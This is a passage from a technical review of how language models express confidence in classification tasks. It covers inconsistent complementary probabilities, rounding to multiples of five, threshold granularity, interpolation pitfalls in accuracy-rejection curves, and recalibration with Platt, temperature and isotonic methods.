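Conversion makes the two probabilities sum to one, but the numbers a model gives in separate calls may not. Freedman and Toni tested seven models from 2023 and 2024 on 400 uncertain claims (100 for GPT-4o) and their negations. On average, the two probabilities summed to less than 90% or more than 110% for 72% of the pairs, ranging from 53% for GPT-4o mini to 94% for Llama 3 8B. Each probability was the mean of five replies, so random variation between replies explains little of this. Telling the models to think step by step left the average almost unchanged, at 73%.

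In Li and colleagues' test, the written probabilities from Qwen3.8-27B, a much newer model, were usually close to consistent. Only 12% of the pairs were off by more than 0.1, but those were often off by a lot. Both probabilities were on the same side of 0.5 in 57 pairs, and in 47 of those both were above it. The same model's token probabilities erred in the other direction, with both below 0.5 in 196 of the 480 pairs.

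The prompt in that test asked for the probabilities of "yes" and "no" together, like the third prompt above, and the researchers rescaled them to sum to one. The answers to the two separate questions still disagreed. A model can make the numbers in one reply add up to 100% by subtraction, so a correct total is little evidence that it would give the same probability to a reworded question.

*Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* found larger errors in a small model, Qwen3-4B. On 48 real claims from fact-checking organizations, the sum of the two probabilities differed from one by 0.33 on average. The sum was about 1.35 for claims that the evidence supported and 1.02 for claims that it refuted. The prompts included an earlier probability and the views of four imaginary peers, which a normal classification prompt would not include.

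The same study tested whether negation caused the mismatch by describing both outcomes positively, for example "the token is red" and "the token is blue". All three small models still failed, and the mismatch was two to ten times as large as the change caused by an ordinary paraphrase. However, when Qwen3-4B was given the evidence, 215 of its 288 pairs summed to exactly one. Reminding the models that the two outcomes were complementary helped Gemma 3 4B but made Qwen3-4B less consistent when it had no evidence.

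According to support theory, a psychological account of probability judgment that Li and colleagues use for comparison, people's probabilities for a hypothesis and its complement sum to about one. For three or more possibilities, the total usually exceeds one. The commercial model Jev's probabilities for three labels also summed to more than one, with an average total of 1.14.

#### Repairing a mismatch

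Suppose a model gives an email a 70% probability of being spam and, in another call, a 60% probability of being legitimate. The first reply gives s = 0.70 and the second gives s = 1 − 0.60 = 0.40. With q₁ for the written probability of spam and q₀ for that of legitimate mail, one repair is to average the two estimates:

s = (q₁ + 1 − q₀) / 2 = (0.70 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.55.

*Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* proves that this makes the squared error lower than the average of the two estimates' squared errors by exactly (q₁ + q₀ − 1)² / 4. If the email is spam, the two estimates have squared errors of 0.09 and 0.36, which average 0.225. The combined estimate has a squared error of 0.2025, lower by 0.3² / 4 = 0.0225. The 70% estimate alone has an even lower error, but nobody knows in advance which wording will give the better estimate for a given email.

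The other repair is to divide by the total:

s = q₁ / (q₁ + q₀) = 0.70 / 1.30 ≈ 0.54.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, developed this idea for open questions. They argue that confidence is inflated because a model that knows little about a subject becomes suggestible. If it has no information about a person, it may give 60% to a birth year of 1980 and also 60% to 1990, because each prompt presents its year as a possibility. They assume that this multiplies the confidence in competing answers by about the same factor, so dividing each confidence by their total removes the factor. The model generates alternative answers, then rates each in a separate call. A second model reduces the weight of alternatives that repeat one another or don't contradict the original answer.

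The right repair depends on the kind of error. Averaging recovers the true value if both written probabilities are too high by the same amount, and dividing recovers it if both are too high by the same factor. The two results are nearly the same for 70% and 60%, but can differ more when the total is far from one. For 30% and 10%, averaging gives 0.60 and dividing gives 0.75.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin divide by the total only when it exceeds one, because a low total may mean that their list of alternatives left out the true answer. This exception is unnecessary when two labels cover every case.

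On trivia questions, the full method's ECE was on average 0.099 lower than that of the next best method. On a harder set of factual questions, given to GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, it was 0.092 lower. The method also uses agreement between repeated answers, so normalization accounts for only part of the improvement. For a yes/no task, either repair needs two calls, twice as many as a single-shot estimate.

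Asking about both outcomes in one prompt takes less compute than asking about each separately. In an exploratory test in *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints* (2025), a Gemma model reasoned first, then gave the probabilities of a dice event and its complement together. The pairs almost always summed to one, and the estimates were more accurate than those from separate questions. The test introduced the reasoning and the joint question at the same time, so it is unclear which of them helped. A model can also calculate the odds of a dice event, which it can't do for most classifications of emails or patients.

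### How measurement choices change the comparison with token probabilities

Whether written confidence or token probability looks better depends partly on the prompt used to obtain the token probability. The model may assign an answer one probability after the bare question and a quite different one after a prompt that requests a guess and a confidence.

*Same Answer, Different Confidence* measured this on all 20 combinations of five open models and four question-answering datasets. Each model gave an answer and a written confidence in one reply. The researchers kept the answer, the written confidence and the judgment of whether the answer was right fixed, and computed the answer's token probability after different prompts.

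| | Average confidence | ECE | AUC, right against wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written confidence | | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.149 | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token probability after the original prompt | 0.732 | 0.308 | 0.757 |

Written confidence ranked the answers better than the token probability after the bare question, but worse than the token probability after the original prompt. Average ECE for the token probabilities was almost the same in both cases, although it changed substantially within the 20 combinations. Token probabilities were mostly too low after the bare question and too high after the original prompt. The lower probabilities were therefore better calibrated on datasets where the models were often wrong, and the higher ones on datasets where the models were usually right. On average, changing the prompt changed the difference in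 ECE between written and token confidence by 0.287, nearly as much as the average size of that difference (0.304). In eight of the 20 combinations, it reversed which of the two was better calibrated.

Most of the change came from the instructions in the prompt. Telling the model to reply with only a short guess was enough to remove the written number's advantage in ranking, even though this prompt did not mention confidence. A report that compares written numbers with token probabilities should therefore give the full text of both prompts. For a program that scores its own answers, the sensible choice is the token probability given the prompt that produced the answer.

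The effect was smaller when the models chose from listed options by letter, which is closer to classification. The change in AUC then averaged 0.043 and never reversed the ranking of the two methods. The change in ECE was at most 0.057 for four of the models, but 0.148 and 0.343 on two datasets for Qwen3.5-9B. Listing the labels therefore seems to reduce the effect of the choice of prompt without eliminating it.

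Changing the prompt can also change the answer. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) used one prompt to read the probabilities of the option letters and another to get an answer with a written confidence. On AfriMMLU, a set of four-option questions in 16 African languages, seven open models chose the same option under both prompts only 73% of the time. The models were right about half as often in these languages as in English, and a model that is close to guessing may switch options easily. The figure could be quite different for English or for yes/no questions.

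When the two prompts produce different answers, their confidences refer to different claims. On questions where both prompts gave a usable answer, written confidence had an ECE of 0.561 in the African languages, compared with 0.429 for token probability, while in English the two were about equal. The changed answers could account for some of that difference, but written confidence was also worse calibrated on the questions where both prompts chose the same option. Grimbly suggests fixing the answer before asking for confidence, which would separate the effect of changing answers from the effect of asking for confidence in words, but would also introduce any effect of having committed to an answer.

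In a yes/no task, a simpler solution is to convert each confidence into a class probability, the chance of "yes". If one prompt produces "yes, 60%" and another produces "no, 55%", the confidences are hard to compare because they describe different answers. The class probabilities are 0.60 and 0.45, and a researcher can score both against the same true label without making the answers match.

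## Why written confidence offers few usable thresholds

A system that accepts confident answers and passes the rest to a person needs a threshold. Cases with equal confidence fall on the same side of it, so the system must accept all of them or none. The five emails in the earlier example had confidences of 0.95, 0.95, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.55, so the system can accept two, four or five of them, but not three. In general, a score with V distinct values allows at most V useful thresholds, however well it ranks the cases.

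The number of usable thresholds often falls when one threshold applies to both labels. The system then compares the threshold with the folded confidence, q = max(s, 1 − s), so class probabilities of s = 0.1 and s = 0.9 both give q = 0.9. On one dataset, Sun and colleagues got four different class probabilities from GPT-4o mini but only two values of q.

Separate thresholds for "yes" and "no" undo this merging. If s takes the values 0.05, 0.15, 0.85 and 0.95, a shared threshold can accept either the two extreme values or all four, while separate thresholds give eight ways to accept at least some of the cases. Separate thresholds also make sense if "yes" and "no" are right at different rates. A spam filter that only decides which emails to delete avoids the merging too, because it compares s itself with a threshold. Both approaches are still limited to the confidence values the model wrote.

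### Nine models, six levels

Sun and colleagues counted the confidence levels for nine models from 2024 and 2025, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 70B. They used three sets of about 1,000 cases each: BoolQ (yes/no questions), MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) and PubMedQA (biomedical yes/no questions). Between 62% and 66% of the cases were positive. They excluded two of the 27 combinations of model and dataset because too many replies were unreadable. They tested each of the remaining 25 on the held-out 30% of cases (about 300) and compared seven scores.

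| Score | Calls per case | How they built it |
|---|---|---|
| Written confidence | 1 | converted to a class probability |
| Sub-question average | 10 | mean score on ten simpler questions, such as how far the wording of two sentences overlaps |
| Learned sub-question score | 10 | logistic regression on the same ten scores |
| Recalibrated sub-question score | 10 | the learned score, adjusted on more labelled cases |
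| Paraphrase average | 10 | mean class probability from ten rewordings of the prompt |
| Learned paraphrase score | 10 | logistic regression on those ten probabilities |
| Best three sub-questions | 3 | the best of all 120 sets of three, as an upper bound and not for real use |

Sun and colleagues measured ranking by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are positive, and recall is the share of positive cases that the system flags. Random scores have an expected area equal to the base rate π, so they rescaled the area to (area − π) / (1 − π), which is 0 for random scores and 1 for a perfect ranking. Written confidence averaged 0.80 on this scale and ranged from 0.41 to 0.95.

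The average is probably somewhat too high. GPT-5 nano used a single confidence level on all three datasets, so it should score about 0. But its areas were 0.811 to 0.830, which match (1 + π) / 2, the area under a straight line from the curve's conventional starting point, at a precision of 1, to the only point that a constant score can reach. Rescaling turns this area into a score of 0.5. The same effect adds at most a few hundredths for an accurate model, because its precision is already close to 1, so the good ranking of the stronger models is real. But the lowest score, 0.41, is below the 0.5 that a constant would get.

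Written confidence had a median of only six levels across combinations, with a range of 1 to 13. In the median combination, 58% of cases shared one level. There was rarely a threshold that would accept just the most confident 70% of cases.

#### Token probabilities

Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o mini also returned token probabilities. These ranked the cases slightly better than written confidence, raising the unscaled area by 0.003 to 0.050. They had 24 to 91 levels after rounding to four decimals. However, q was above 0.99 for 65% to 94% of the cases.

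Dividing the log odds by a constant spreads out values of q close to 1. Log odds of 8 and 10 give q = 0.9997 and q = 0.99995, and a menu of thresholds in steps of 0.005 can't separate them. Dividing both log odds by 4 gives q = 0.88 and q = 0.92. With a menu like this, the division raised the share of cases that GPT-4o mini could handle at a 5% error rate from 0–5% to 63–75%. It doesn't help a program that stores exact values and can set any threshold, because the order and the ties stay the same.

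#### Ten queries per case

Combining ten queries gave far more distinct values. The recalibrated sub-question score took a median of 228 different values across the roughly 300 test cases, and the most common value was shared by only 3% of them.

The ranking rarely improved. The learned sub-question score beat written confidence in four of the 25 combinations, and the learned paraphrase score did so in nine. Most of the gains were in weak models. For Llama 3.1 8B on MNLI, paraphrases raised the unscaled area from 0.799 to 0.952. Where a model's accuracy was above about 90%, the average change was −0.048. The straight-line effect, which favours scores with few levels, could explain part of a loss that small. It can't explain the larger losses for GPT-4.1 mini, whose area fell from 0.976 to 0.772 on BoolQ and from 0.953 to 0.667 on PubMedQA when sub-questions replaced its written confidence.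 Paraphrases kept its area at about 0.96 on both datasets, so the sub-questions caused those losses.

More thresholds did not reliably mean fewer errors among the accepted cases. Averaged over all thresholds, written confidence had the lower error rate in 12 combinations and the recalibrated sub-question score had the lower rate in 10.

Simple averages did worst. On MNLI, where "does not follow" was the positive class, the sub-question average had an area of 0.462, below the 0.66 expected from random scores. Several sub-questions gave high scores to sentences that do follow, and averaging counted those scores as evidence for the positive class. Logistic regression gave those sub-questions negative weights and reached 0.912. The paraphrase average was also below chance, at 0.587. This is odd because ten converted answers to the same question should all favor the same class. Perhaps some rewordings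 asked whether the sentence does follow, so that "yes" meant the negative class.

Sun and colleagues recommend written confidence for strong models, with ten queries only when someone needs fine control over the threshold. This seems reasonable, but the evidence is limited to three English datasets with similar base rates, and the token-probability results come from two models. The learned scores also need at least 155 labelled examples. The reported shares of cases handled at a given error rate use the threshold that worked best on the test cases, so a threshold chosen in advance would do somewhat worse.

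### Rounding to 0 and 5

Folding explains only part of the shortage of distinct values. In *Enabling Fine-Grained Operating Points for Black-Box LLMs*, Beyazit, Navaneet and colleagues (2025) asked three models for the probability of each label, which left nothing to convert or fold. Across about 42,000 cases from 11 datasets, on subjects from film reviews to heart disease, Claude 3 Sonnet wrote 16 distinct values, Amazon's Nova Pro wrote 23, and a version of Qwen 32B trained on DeepSeek R1's output wrote 21. The Qwen model's token probabilities took 41,671 distinct values, nearly one for every case.

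They also measured the smallest step by which a user could adjust recall anywhere on its range. For the Qwen model, the step was 0.22 with written probabilities and 0.03 with token probabilities. For Claude's written probabilities, it was 0.45.

Most of the written probabilities ended in 0 or 5, whatever the task, while the first decimal digit varied much more. Beyazit and colleagues suggest that models learned to round from people, who like round numbers. The rounding loses detail but keeps the general order, since the curves from written and token probabilities had similar shapes.

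Newer models also round their confidence. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, by prompting each for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. Each model used between 15 and 28 of the 101 possible values, and 89% to 97% of the confidence scores were multiples of five. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 on 68% of the questions and answered 79% of those correctly.

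Models still favored multiples of five on unusual scales, though less strongly. On a scale from 0 to 73, 71% to 83% of the replies were multiples of five. On a scale from 3 to 38, some models often ignored the limits, with up to 21% of one model's replies well outside them. A scale from 0 to 20 worked best. For every model, it separated right answers from wrong ones better than the 0–100 scale did, relative to the model's accuracy. The improvement was modest (from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2, where 1 is ideal), and a 0–20 scale doesn't provide many more thresholds because it allows at most 21 values.

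Models also use few distinct confidence values in other tasks. In machine translation, *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026) found at most 11 levels in numerical confidence, compared with six on a verbal scale. Merdjanovska and colleagues turned on step-by-step reasoning in Qwen3-32B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but about 90% of the written confidences still fell on each model's five most common values.

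### Asking for more digits

The obvious remedy is to request a more precise number. It usually produces more values, but the effect on ranking has varied.

| Test | Request | Distinct values | Ranking of positive above negative cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, six combinations | three decimals | not reported | worse in all six |
| Beyazit and colleagues, Claude 3 Sonnet | two decimals | 15 → 41 | AUC 0.77 → 0.74 |
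| Beyazit and colleagues, Claude 3 Sonnet | avoid multiples of 0.05 | 15 → 34 | AUC 0.77 → 0.79 |
| Beyazit and colleagues, Qwen 32B | calculate from weighted features | 28 → 179 | AUC 0.79 → 0.66 |

The two Claude results come from all 11 datasets pooled. Within single datasets, both requests left the average AUC almost unchanged.

Asking GPT-4o mini for extra digits lowered its area on PubMedQA from 0.936 to 0.580, below the 0.62 expected from random scores. Sun and colleagues conclude that the extra digits are noise, but noise in the third decimal can't fully explain the drop. It could only reorder cases that were already tied or nearly tied, which would barely affect the ranking. The request must have changed the model's estimates themselves.

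The Qwen result is similar. The most detailed prompt told the model to give each feature of the case a precise numerical value, choose weights and calculate a probability from them. The resulting probabilities weren't round numbers, but the model judged the cases worse with this method.

In a more favourable test, reported in *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models*, Wang, Szarvas and colleagues (2024) asked Claude 3 Sonnet for the sentiment of about 25,000 film reviews. Without further instructions, it mostly wrote one decimal place, which allows 11 values. When asked for two, it produced a visibly smoother precision-recall curve, and accuracy rose slightly, from 94.2% to 94.6%. ECE worsened slightly, from 0.010 to 0.018, as did log loss, from 0.184 to 0.187.

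The largest gap in any bin fell from 52.5 to 10.2 percentage points, but this measure can depend on a bin with only a few reviews. Before recalibration, it had fallen from 45.0 to 13.6 when Wang and colleagues merely made the model's sampling more random. They reported no AUC, so the test shows finer control over the threshold but not whether ranking improved.

Going from one decimal place to two may be safer than going from two to three, since models already write numbers such as 0.85 and 0.95 without being asked to. Precision can also hurt calibration. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that calibration generally worsened when models wrote a probability directly instead of choosing from a list of ranges.

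### Ties and the accuracy-rejection curve

Ties also affect how researchers compare methods. An accuracy-rejection curve shows accuracy on the remaining cases as a system rejects more of the least confident ones. By convention, accuracy is 1 once the system has rejected every case. A larger area under the curve is better.

A score with few values gives only a few points on this curve, and the area depends on how one joins them. Linear interpolation draws straight lines between the points. Stepwise interpolation holds accuracy constant until the next available threshold.

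Suppose a model is right on 80% of 900 cases with high confidence and on 50% of 100 cases with low confidence. Its accuracy is 0.77 with no rejections and 0.80 after it rejects the 100. The two areas are

stepwise: 0.1 × 0.77 + 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.797

linear: 0.1 × (0.77 + 0.80)/2 + 0.9 × (0.80 + 1)/2 = 0.889.

Nearly all the difference comes from the line between 0.80 and 1. No system could follow that line using this score, because rejecting some of the 900 tied cases at random would leave accuracy on the rest at about 0.80.

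Merdjanovska and colleagues showed how much this matters with Qwen3-32B on four classification datasets.

| Method | Area, linear (rank) | Area, stepwise (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among four answers | 0.808 (1) | 0.683 (5) |
| Written confidence | 0.758 (2) | 0.713 (4) |
| Two guesses, each with a probability | 0.757 (3) | 0.731 (2) |
| Average of four written confidences | 0.741 (4) | 0.734 (1) |
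| Token probability of the label | 0.723 (5) | 0.723 (3) |

Agreement among four answers can take very few values, and with Claude 3.7 Sonnet it dropped from first to last of four methods.

Linear interpolation can give even a useless score a high area. Random confidences had an area of 0.652, which should be close to the model's accuracy. A model with that accuracy and the same confidence for every case would have a linear area of (0.652 + 1)/2 = 0.826, higher than every method in the table. Merdjanovska and colleagues found linear interpolation in the public code of several earlier studies. They trace it partly to a general-purpose area function in scikit-learn, a software library that has no dedicated function for this curve. Published areas for written confidence are therefore hard to compare unless the papers state which interpolation rule they used.

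AUC does not have this problem, because it counts each tie as half.

### Weighting each digit by its probability

Merdjanovska and colleagues also propose a way to get more values from one written confidence. Their method averages over all the digits the model could have written, weighted by their token probabilities:

c = Σ 10d · P(tens digit = d) + Σ d · P(units digit = d), with d from 0 to 9.

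Suppose the tens digit is 9 with probability 0.7 and 8 with probability 0.3, and the units digit is 5 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2. Then

c = (90 × 0.7 + 80 × 0.3) + (5 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.2) = 87 + 4 = 91%.

For another email, the model might also write "95%" but assign a probability of 0.95 to the 9 and 0.05 to the 8. With the same units digit, its confidence would be 93.5%, so the two emails would no longer tie. If the answer is "no", the program still has to convert this confidence into a class probability.

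The formula is approximate because the units digit depends on the tens digit. The model's probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 apply after a 9. If 5 and 0 were equally likely after an 8, the exact average would be 0.7 × 94 + 0.3 × 82.5 = 90.55%. The error is small here, and avoiding it would take an extra run of the model for each possible tens digit.

The formula also assumes that every digit is a separate token, and it needs an exception for "100%". *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification* (2026) notes that some tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, treat "85" as one token and others treat it as two. If the whole number is one token, the scoring program can multiply each candidate number by its probability and add the results, without any approximation about separate digits. *Zero-shot Large Language Models for Automatic Readability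 Assessment* (2026) scores texts this way.

With Qwen3-32B, weighting the digits raised the number of distinct values per dataset from 8–12 to 630–2,227. The stepwise area rose from 0.713 to 0.736. Averaging four written confidences raised it about as much but took four times as much computation. ECE hardly changed (0.235 against 0.234). Merdjanovska and colleagues could not test the method on Claude because the service they used did not return token probabilities.

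### Information and noise

A score can gain thousands of values without distinguishing cases any better. Beyazit and colleagues added a random amount to each written probability, always less than the distance to the next higher value. Cases with different probabilities kept their order, and tied cases were ordered randomly. On the pooled data, this increased the number of distinct values for Claude from 15 to 18,673, while the area under the precision-recall curve stayed about the same (0.73 before and 0.72 after).

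Random tie-breaking is useful if a team can review exactly 300 cases a day and 500 are tied, because it lets the system send only 300 of them. However, those 300 are no more likely to contain errors than the 200 it keeps. Two patients with the same written risk might also be treated differently by chance, which may be hard to defend.

Extra information should raise the AUC, whereas random tie-breaking leaves it unchanged on average. Random tie-breaking can still increase the stepwise area, because it fills in the points between thresholds. Some of the 2.3 points gained by weighting digits may therefore have come from breaking ties, regardless of the order. The AUC for separating right from wrong answers rose by only 0.009, from 0.661 to 0.670.

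The same doubt applies to Merdjanovska and colleagues' example of the method's practical value. On 872 sentences from film reviews, rejecting 23.6% by written confidence gave an accuracy of 97.9%, and the next threshold rejected 39.7% and gave 98.7%. With weighted digits, rejecting 28.1% reached 98%. But by these percentages, the 140 or so tied sentences between the two thresholds included about seven errors. Rejecting some 25 of those sentences at random would also bring accuracy to 98% on average, with only about 26% of all sentences rejected. Much of the benefit in this example is therefore available without the digits, though a difference of one or two errors could reverse the comparison, so it doesn't show that the digits carry no information.

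By this standard, asking the model again can add information. Beyazit and colleagues averaged 20 written probabilities from Claude for each case, which raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.73 to 0.78. A small network trained on labelled examples reached 0.79 using two written probabilities and random noise, though with a wide margin of error. With only one written probability, it reached 0.74.

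Sun and colleagues also checked for noise by adding small random amounts to written confidence in 18 combinations. In 17 of them, the share of cases the system could accept at a given error rate did not change. The extra levels from ten queries did increase that share at a 5% error rate in 11 of the 25 combinations, so they carried some information in those 11.

Token probabilities are also somewhat noisy. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) sent ChatGPT the same request to grade a piece of research five times. The probability of a "3" was 90% once, 82% twice and 92% twice, with the rest on "4", so the weighted average grade ranged from 3.08 to 3.18. If the probabilities for yes/no labels vary as much, many of the 41,671 values that Beyazit and colleagues counted would change order on a second run. Sending a few dozen cases twice would show how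 far apart two scores must be before the difference exceeds the noise.

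## Recalibrating with labelled examples

Suppose a model's answers at 95% confidence are right only 70% of the time. A program can replace 0.95 with 0.70. Recalibration extends this to every reported value by fitting a function to labelled cases and applying it to new ones. The model does not change, and each new case still takes one call.

### Three functions to fit

Platt scaling, which John Platt introduced in 1999, works on log odds, logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)). It takes a class probability s and returns a corrected one, s′:

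logit(s′) = a · logit(s) + b

The program finds the a and b that give the lowest log loss on the labelled examples. A value of a below 1 makes the probabilities less extreme, and b moves all of them towards one label. For example, with a = 0.5 and b = −1, a probability of 0.95 becomes 0.62 and one of 0.05 becomes 0.08.

Temperature scaling is the case b = 0, which leaves one number to fit, the temperature T = 1/a. Setting T = 2 changes 0.95 to 0.81 and 0.05 to 0.19, and leaves 0.50 unchanged.

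Isotonic regression requires only that a higher reported probability never gets a lower corrected one, and it assumes no formula for the curve. The program sorts the reported values and computes the share of positive cases at each. Wherever a share is lower than the one before it, the program merges the two groups and uses their joint share, repeating this until the shares never fall. Suppose 4 of 10 cases are positive at s = 0.6, 3 of 10 at 0.7 and 8 of 10 at 0.9. The groups at 0.6 and 0.7 merge, so both values become 0.35, and 0.9 becomes 0.80.

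Each function also accepts answer confidence c, with "right" and "wrong" as the outcomes in place of the two classes.

A written "100%" has infinite log odds, so the program has to replace it with something like 0.99 before using Platt or temperature scaling. Isotonic regression turns a group of three positive cases into a probability of 1, and *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) warns that the method has no minimum group size. That paper's Platt fit pulls a towards 1 and b towards 0 so that a handful of examples can't move the probabilities far. *Pinocchio* (2026) keeps the output of isotonic regression between 0.01 and 0.99.

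Temperature scaling can never move a probability across 0.5. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) proves that if a model always reports more than 50% confidence, no temperature can bring its ECE below 0.5 minus its accuracy. This limit matters for multiple-choice questions, where accuracy can be below 0.5. Gemma 3 1B answered 25.5% of a set of science questions correctly. Temperature scaling lowered its ECE from 0.687 to 0.262, close to the limit of 0.245, while Platt scaling lowered it to 0.030.

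### One curve for both answers

On a yes/no task, it is tempting to fit a single curve to the model's confidence, with "yes" and "no" answers pooled. But such a curve gives both answers the same correction. To see the effect on the class probability, take the pooled Platt fit logit(c′) = a · logit(c) + b. For a "no", s = 1 − c, so logit(s) = −logit(c), and conversion gives

"yes": logit(s′) = a · logit(s) + b
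"no": logit(s′) = a · logit(s) − b

A negative b therefore makes both answers less confident, which is right if both are overconfident. If a model overstates the probability of "yes" in every case, its "yes" answers need less confidence and its "no" answers need more. No single curve fitted to the pooled answers can do both, including one fitted by isotonic regression. A Platt fit on s can correct the overstatement because it adds the same b whichever answer the model gave.

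Temperature scaling can't correct a lean toward "yes" or "no", even if the program fits it to s, because b = 0 makes the formulas for the two answers the same. Fitting T to confidence or to class probability gives the same value, because log loss is the same before and after conversion.

In the rare-class example, 60% of the 50 "yes, 95%" replies and 96.8% of the 950 "no, 95%" replies were right.

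| Fit | "yes, 95%": s = 0.95 becomes | "no, 95%": s = 0.05 becomes | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the three, on pooled confidence | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0475 |
| Temperature scaling, on class probability | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0475 |
| Platt or isotonic, on class probability | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.0411 |

The pooled fit changes nothing because 95% of all the answers are right, which matches the model's confidence. The Platt fit on class probability has a = 0.65 and b = −1.51. Its corrected probabilities add up to 60 expected positive cases, which is the true number. The original probabilities added up to 95.

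The drawback, as with measuring calibration separately for each answer, is that there are fewer examples per label. With 200 labelled cases, about ten would be "yes" answers, and the estimate of 0.60 would have a standard error of about 15 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for the pooled estimate. Labelling extra cases that the model answered "yes" efficiently narrows this gap. This does not bias the share of positives among cases with the same reply, because the selection depends only on the reply, but selecting cases by their true label would change that share.

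A Platt fit on s is a compromise because both answers share a and b. Fitting a separate curve to each answer takes four parameters instead of two, which is hard to justify with ten "yes" answers.

### Taking logarithms first

Programs often apply temperature scaling through softmax, the formula that turns a model's scores into probabilities, with each score divided by T:

pₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

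A model that writes its probabilities as text supplies no scores. If a program puts the written probabilities in place of z, it applies softmax to numbers that are already probabilities. Suppose the model is certain, with 1 for one label and 0 for the other. At T = 1 the formula returns

e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰) = 2.718 / 3.718 ≈ 0.73.

With two labels, a confidence of 100% has become 73%. Wang and colleagues identified this error in 2024 and proved that with K labels the result can't exceed e / (K − 1 + e), which is 4.4% for 60 labels.

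Fitting T hides the problem without solving it. Wang and colleagues found a best temperature of 0.31 on film reviews. A temperature below 1 normally means the model was underconfident, but these written probabilities were overconfident. The curve also has the wrong shape. At this temperature, a written 0.90 rises to 0.93, a written 0.99 falls to 0.96, and no rescaled probability can exceed 0.962.

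Using z = log p fixes this. Then exp(zₖ/T) = pₖ^(1/T), so T = 1 leaves the written probabilities unchanged, and with two labels the result is ordinary temperature scaling of log odds. *Pinocchio* has a milder version of the problem because its logistic regression takes the written confidence as input instead of its log odds. The fitted a and b let the output cover a wide range, but no values of a and b would leave a perfectly calibrated confidence unchanged.

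Wang and colleagues tested this method on three models from 2023 and 2024, asking each model for a probability for every label. They fitted T on 2,000 to 5,000 labelled examples per task and measured ECE on separate examples.

| Task | Claude 2 | Claude 3 Sonnet | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 2 labels | 0.037 → 0.031 (T = 1.12) | 0.052 → 0.010 (T = 0.64) | 0.034 → 0.018 (T = 1.39) |
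| Emotions, 6 labels | 0.071 → 0.033 (T = 1.26) | 0.078 → 0.039 (T = 0.83) | 0.169 → 0.049 (T = 1.75) |
| Requests to a voice assistant, 60 labels | 0.145 → 0.072 (T = 1.53) | 0.111 → 0.078 (T = 1.67) | 0.153 → 0.100 (T = 1.65) |

ECE fell in all nine cases. Claude 3 Sonnet was underconfident on reviews and emotions, so the fit made its probabilities more extreme. On emotions this halved its ECE but worsened its log loss from 2.11 to 2.30. The ECE here pools all labels, so opposite errors on "positive" and "negative" reviews could cancel out.

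The written probabilities did not always sum to one. For both Claude models, they did in over 95% of replies on reviews and emotions, and less often with 60 labels. For Mixtral, they did in 75.5%, 73.8% and 57.8% of replies on the three tasks. Mixtral's totals on film reviews averaged close to one and varied little, so most of the deviations there were probably small. Taking logs and applying softmax also rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

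### Recent results for correctness

Most recent tests of recalibration measure whether confidence matches the chance that an answer is right. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Kumaran, Daw and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model rate their confidence in their answers to four-option factual questions. They fitted isotonic regression on 1,000 questions and tested it on another 1,000. The ECE of written confidence fell from 0.16–0.27 to 0.005–0.032 according to the paper's text, though its table gives 0.001 for GPT-4o.

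These low figures are weak evidence that the confidence is useful. GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right, so reporting 64% for every answer would also give an ECE near zero. Its written confidence had an AUC of only 0.546 for separating right answers from wrong ones, so the recalibrated values may not have been much more informative than a constant 64%. The difference between 0.001 and 0.02 could also be due to chance, which alone moves the accuracy on 1,000 questions by about 1.5 points.

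Shen fitted Platt scaling to written confidence for eleven open models with up to 14 billion parameters, on two sets of multiple-choice questions. Each fit used 200 questions. ECE fell in 21 of the 22 model-task pairs, to between 0.015 and 0.116. The exception, Qwen 2.5 14B on science questions, had started at 0.023. The AUC for separating right from wrong answers never exceeded 0.66. For each pair, Shen also looked for a confidence threshold above which the error rate would be at most 20%, with 95% certainty, and found one for only three pairs.

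Recalibration has little to improve when a model's confidence is already well calibrated. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) reports written confidence before and after isotonic regression for three models on seven datasets. ECE fell in 19 of the 21 combinations, and the two where it rose had started below 0.015.

Test results differ on which function works best. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) recalibrated token probabilities on mathematics problems, again for correctness, and isotonic regression often reduced ECE the most. For Llama 3.1 8B on the hardest problems, it lowered the ECE of the answer's average token probability from 0.622 to 0.064, while temperature scaling lowered it to 0.091. But in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), Platt scaling consistently beat temperature scaling, isotonic regression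 and binning. With few examples, Platt scaling is probably the safer choice because it fits only two numbers. Isotonic regression can fit a rising curve of any shape, but it needs more data to do so reliably.

Ma and colleagues found that just 50 labelled examples brought a large improvement. Fewer were enough on the hardest problems, because a random sample of easy problems contains few errors to learn from. Recalibrating a class probability is similarly difficult when positive cases are rare, because a random sample contains few of them.

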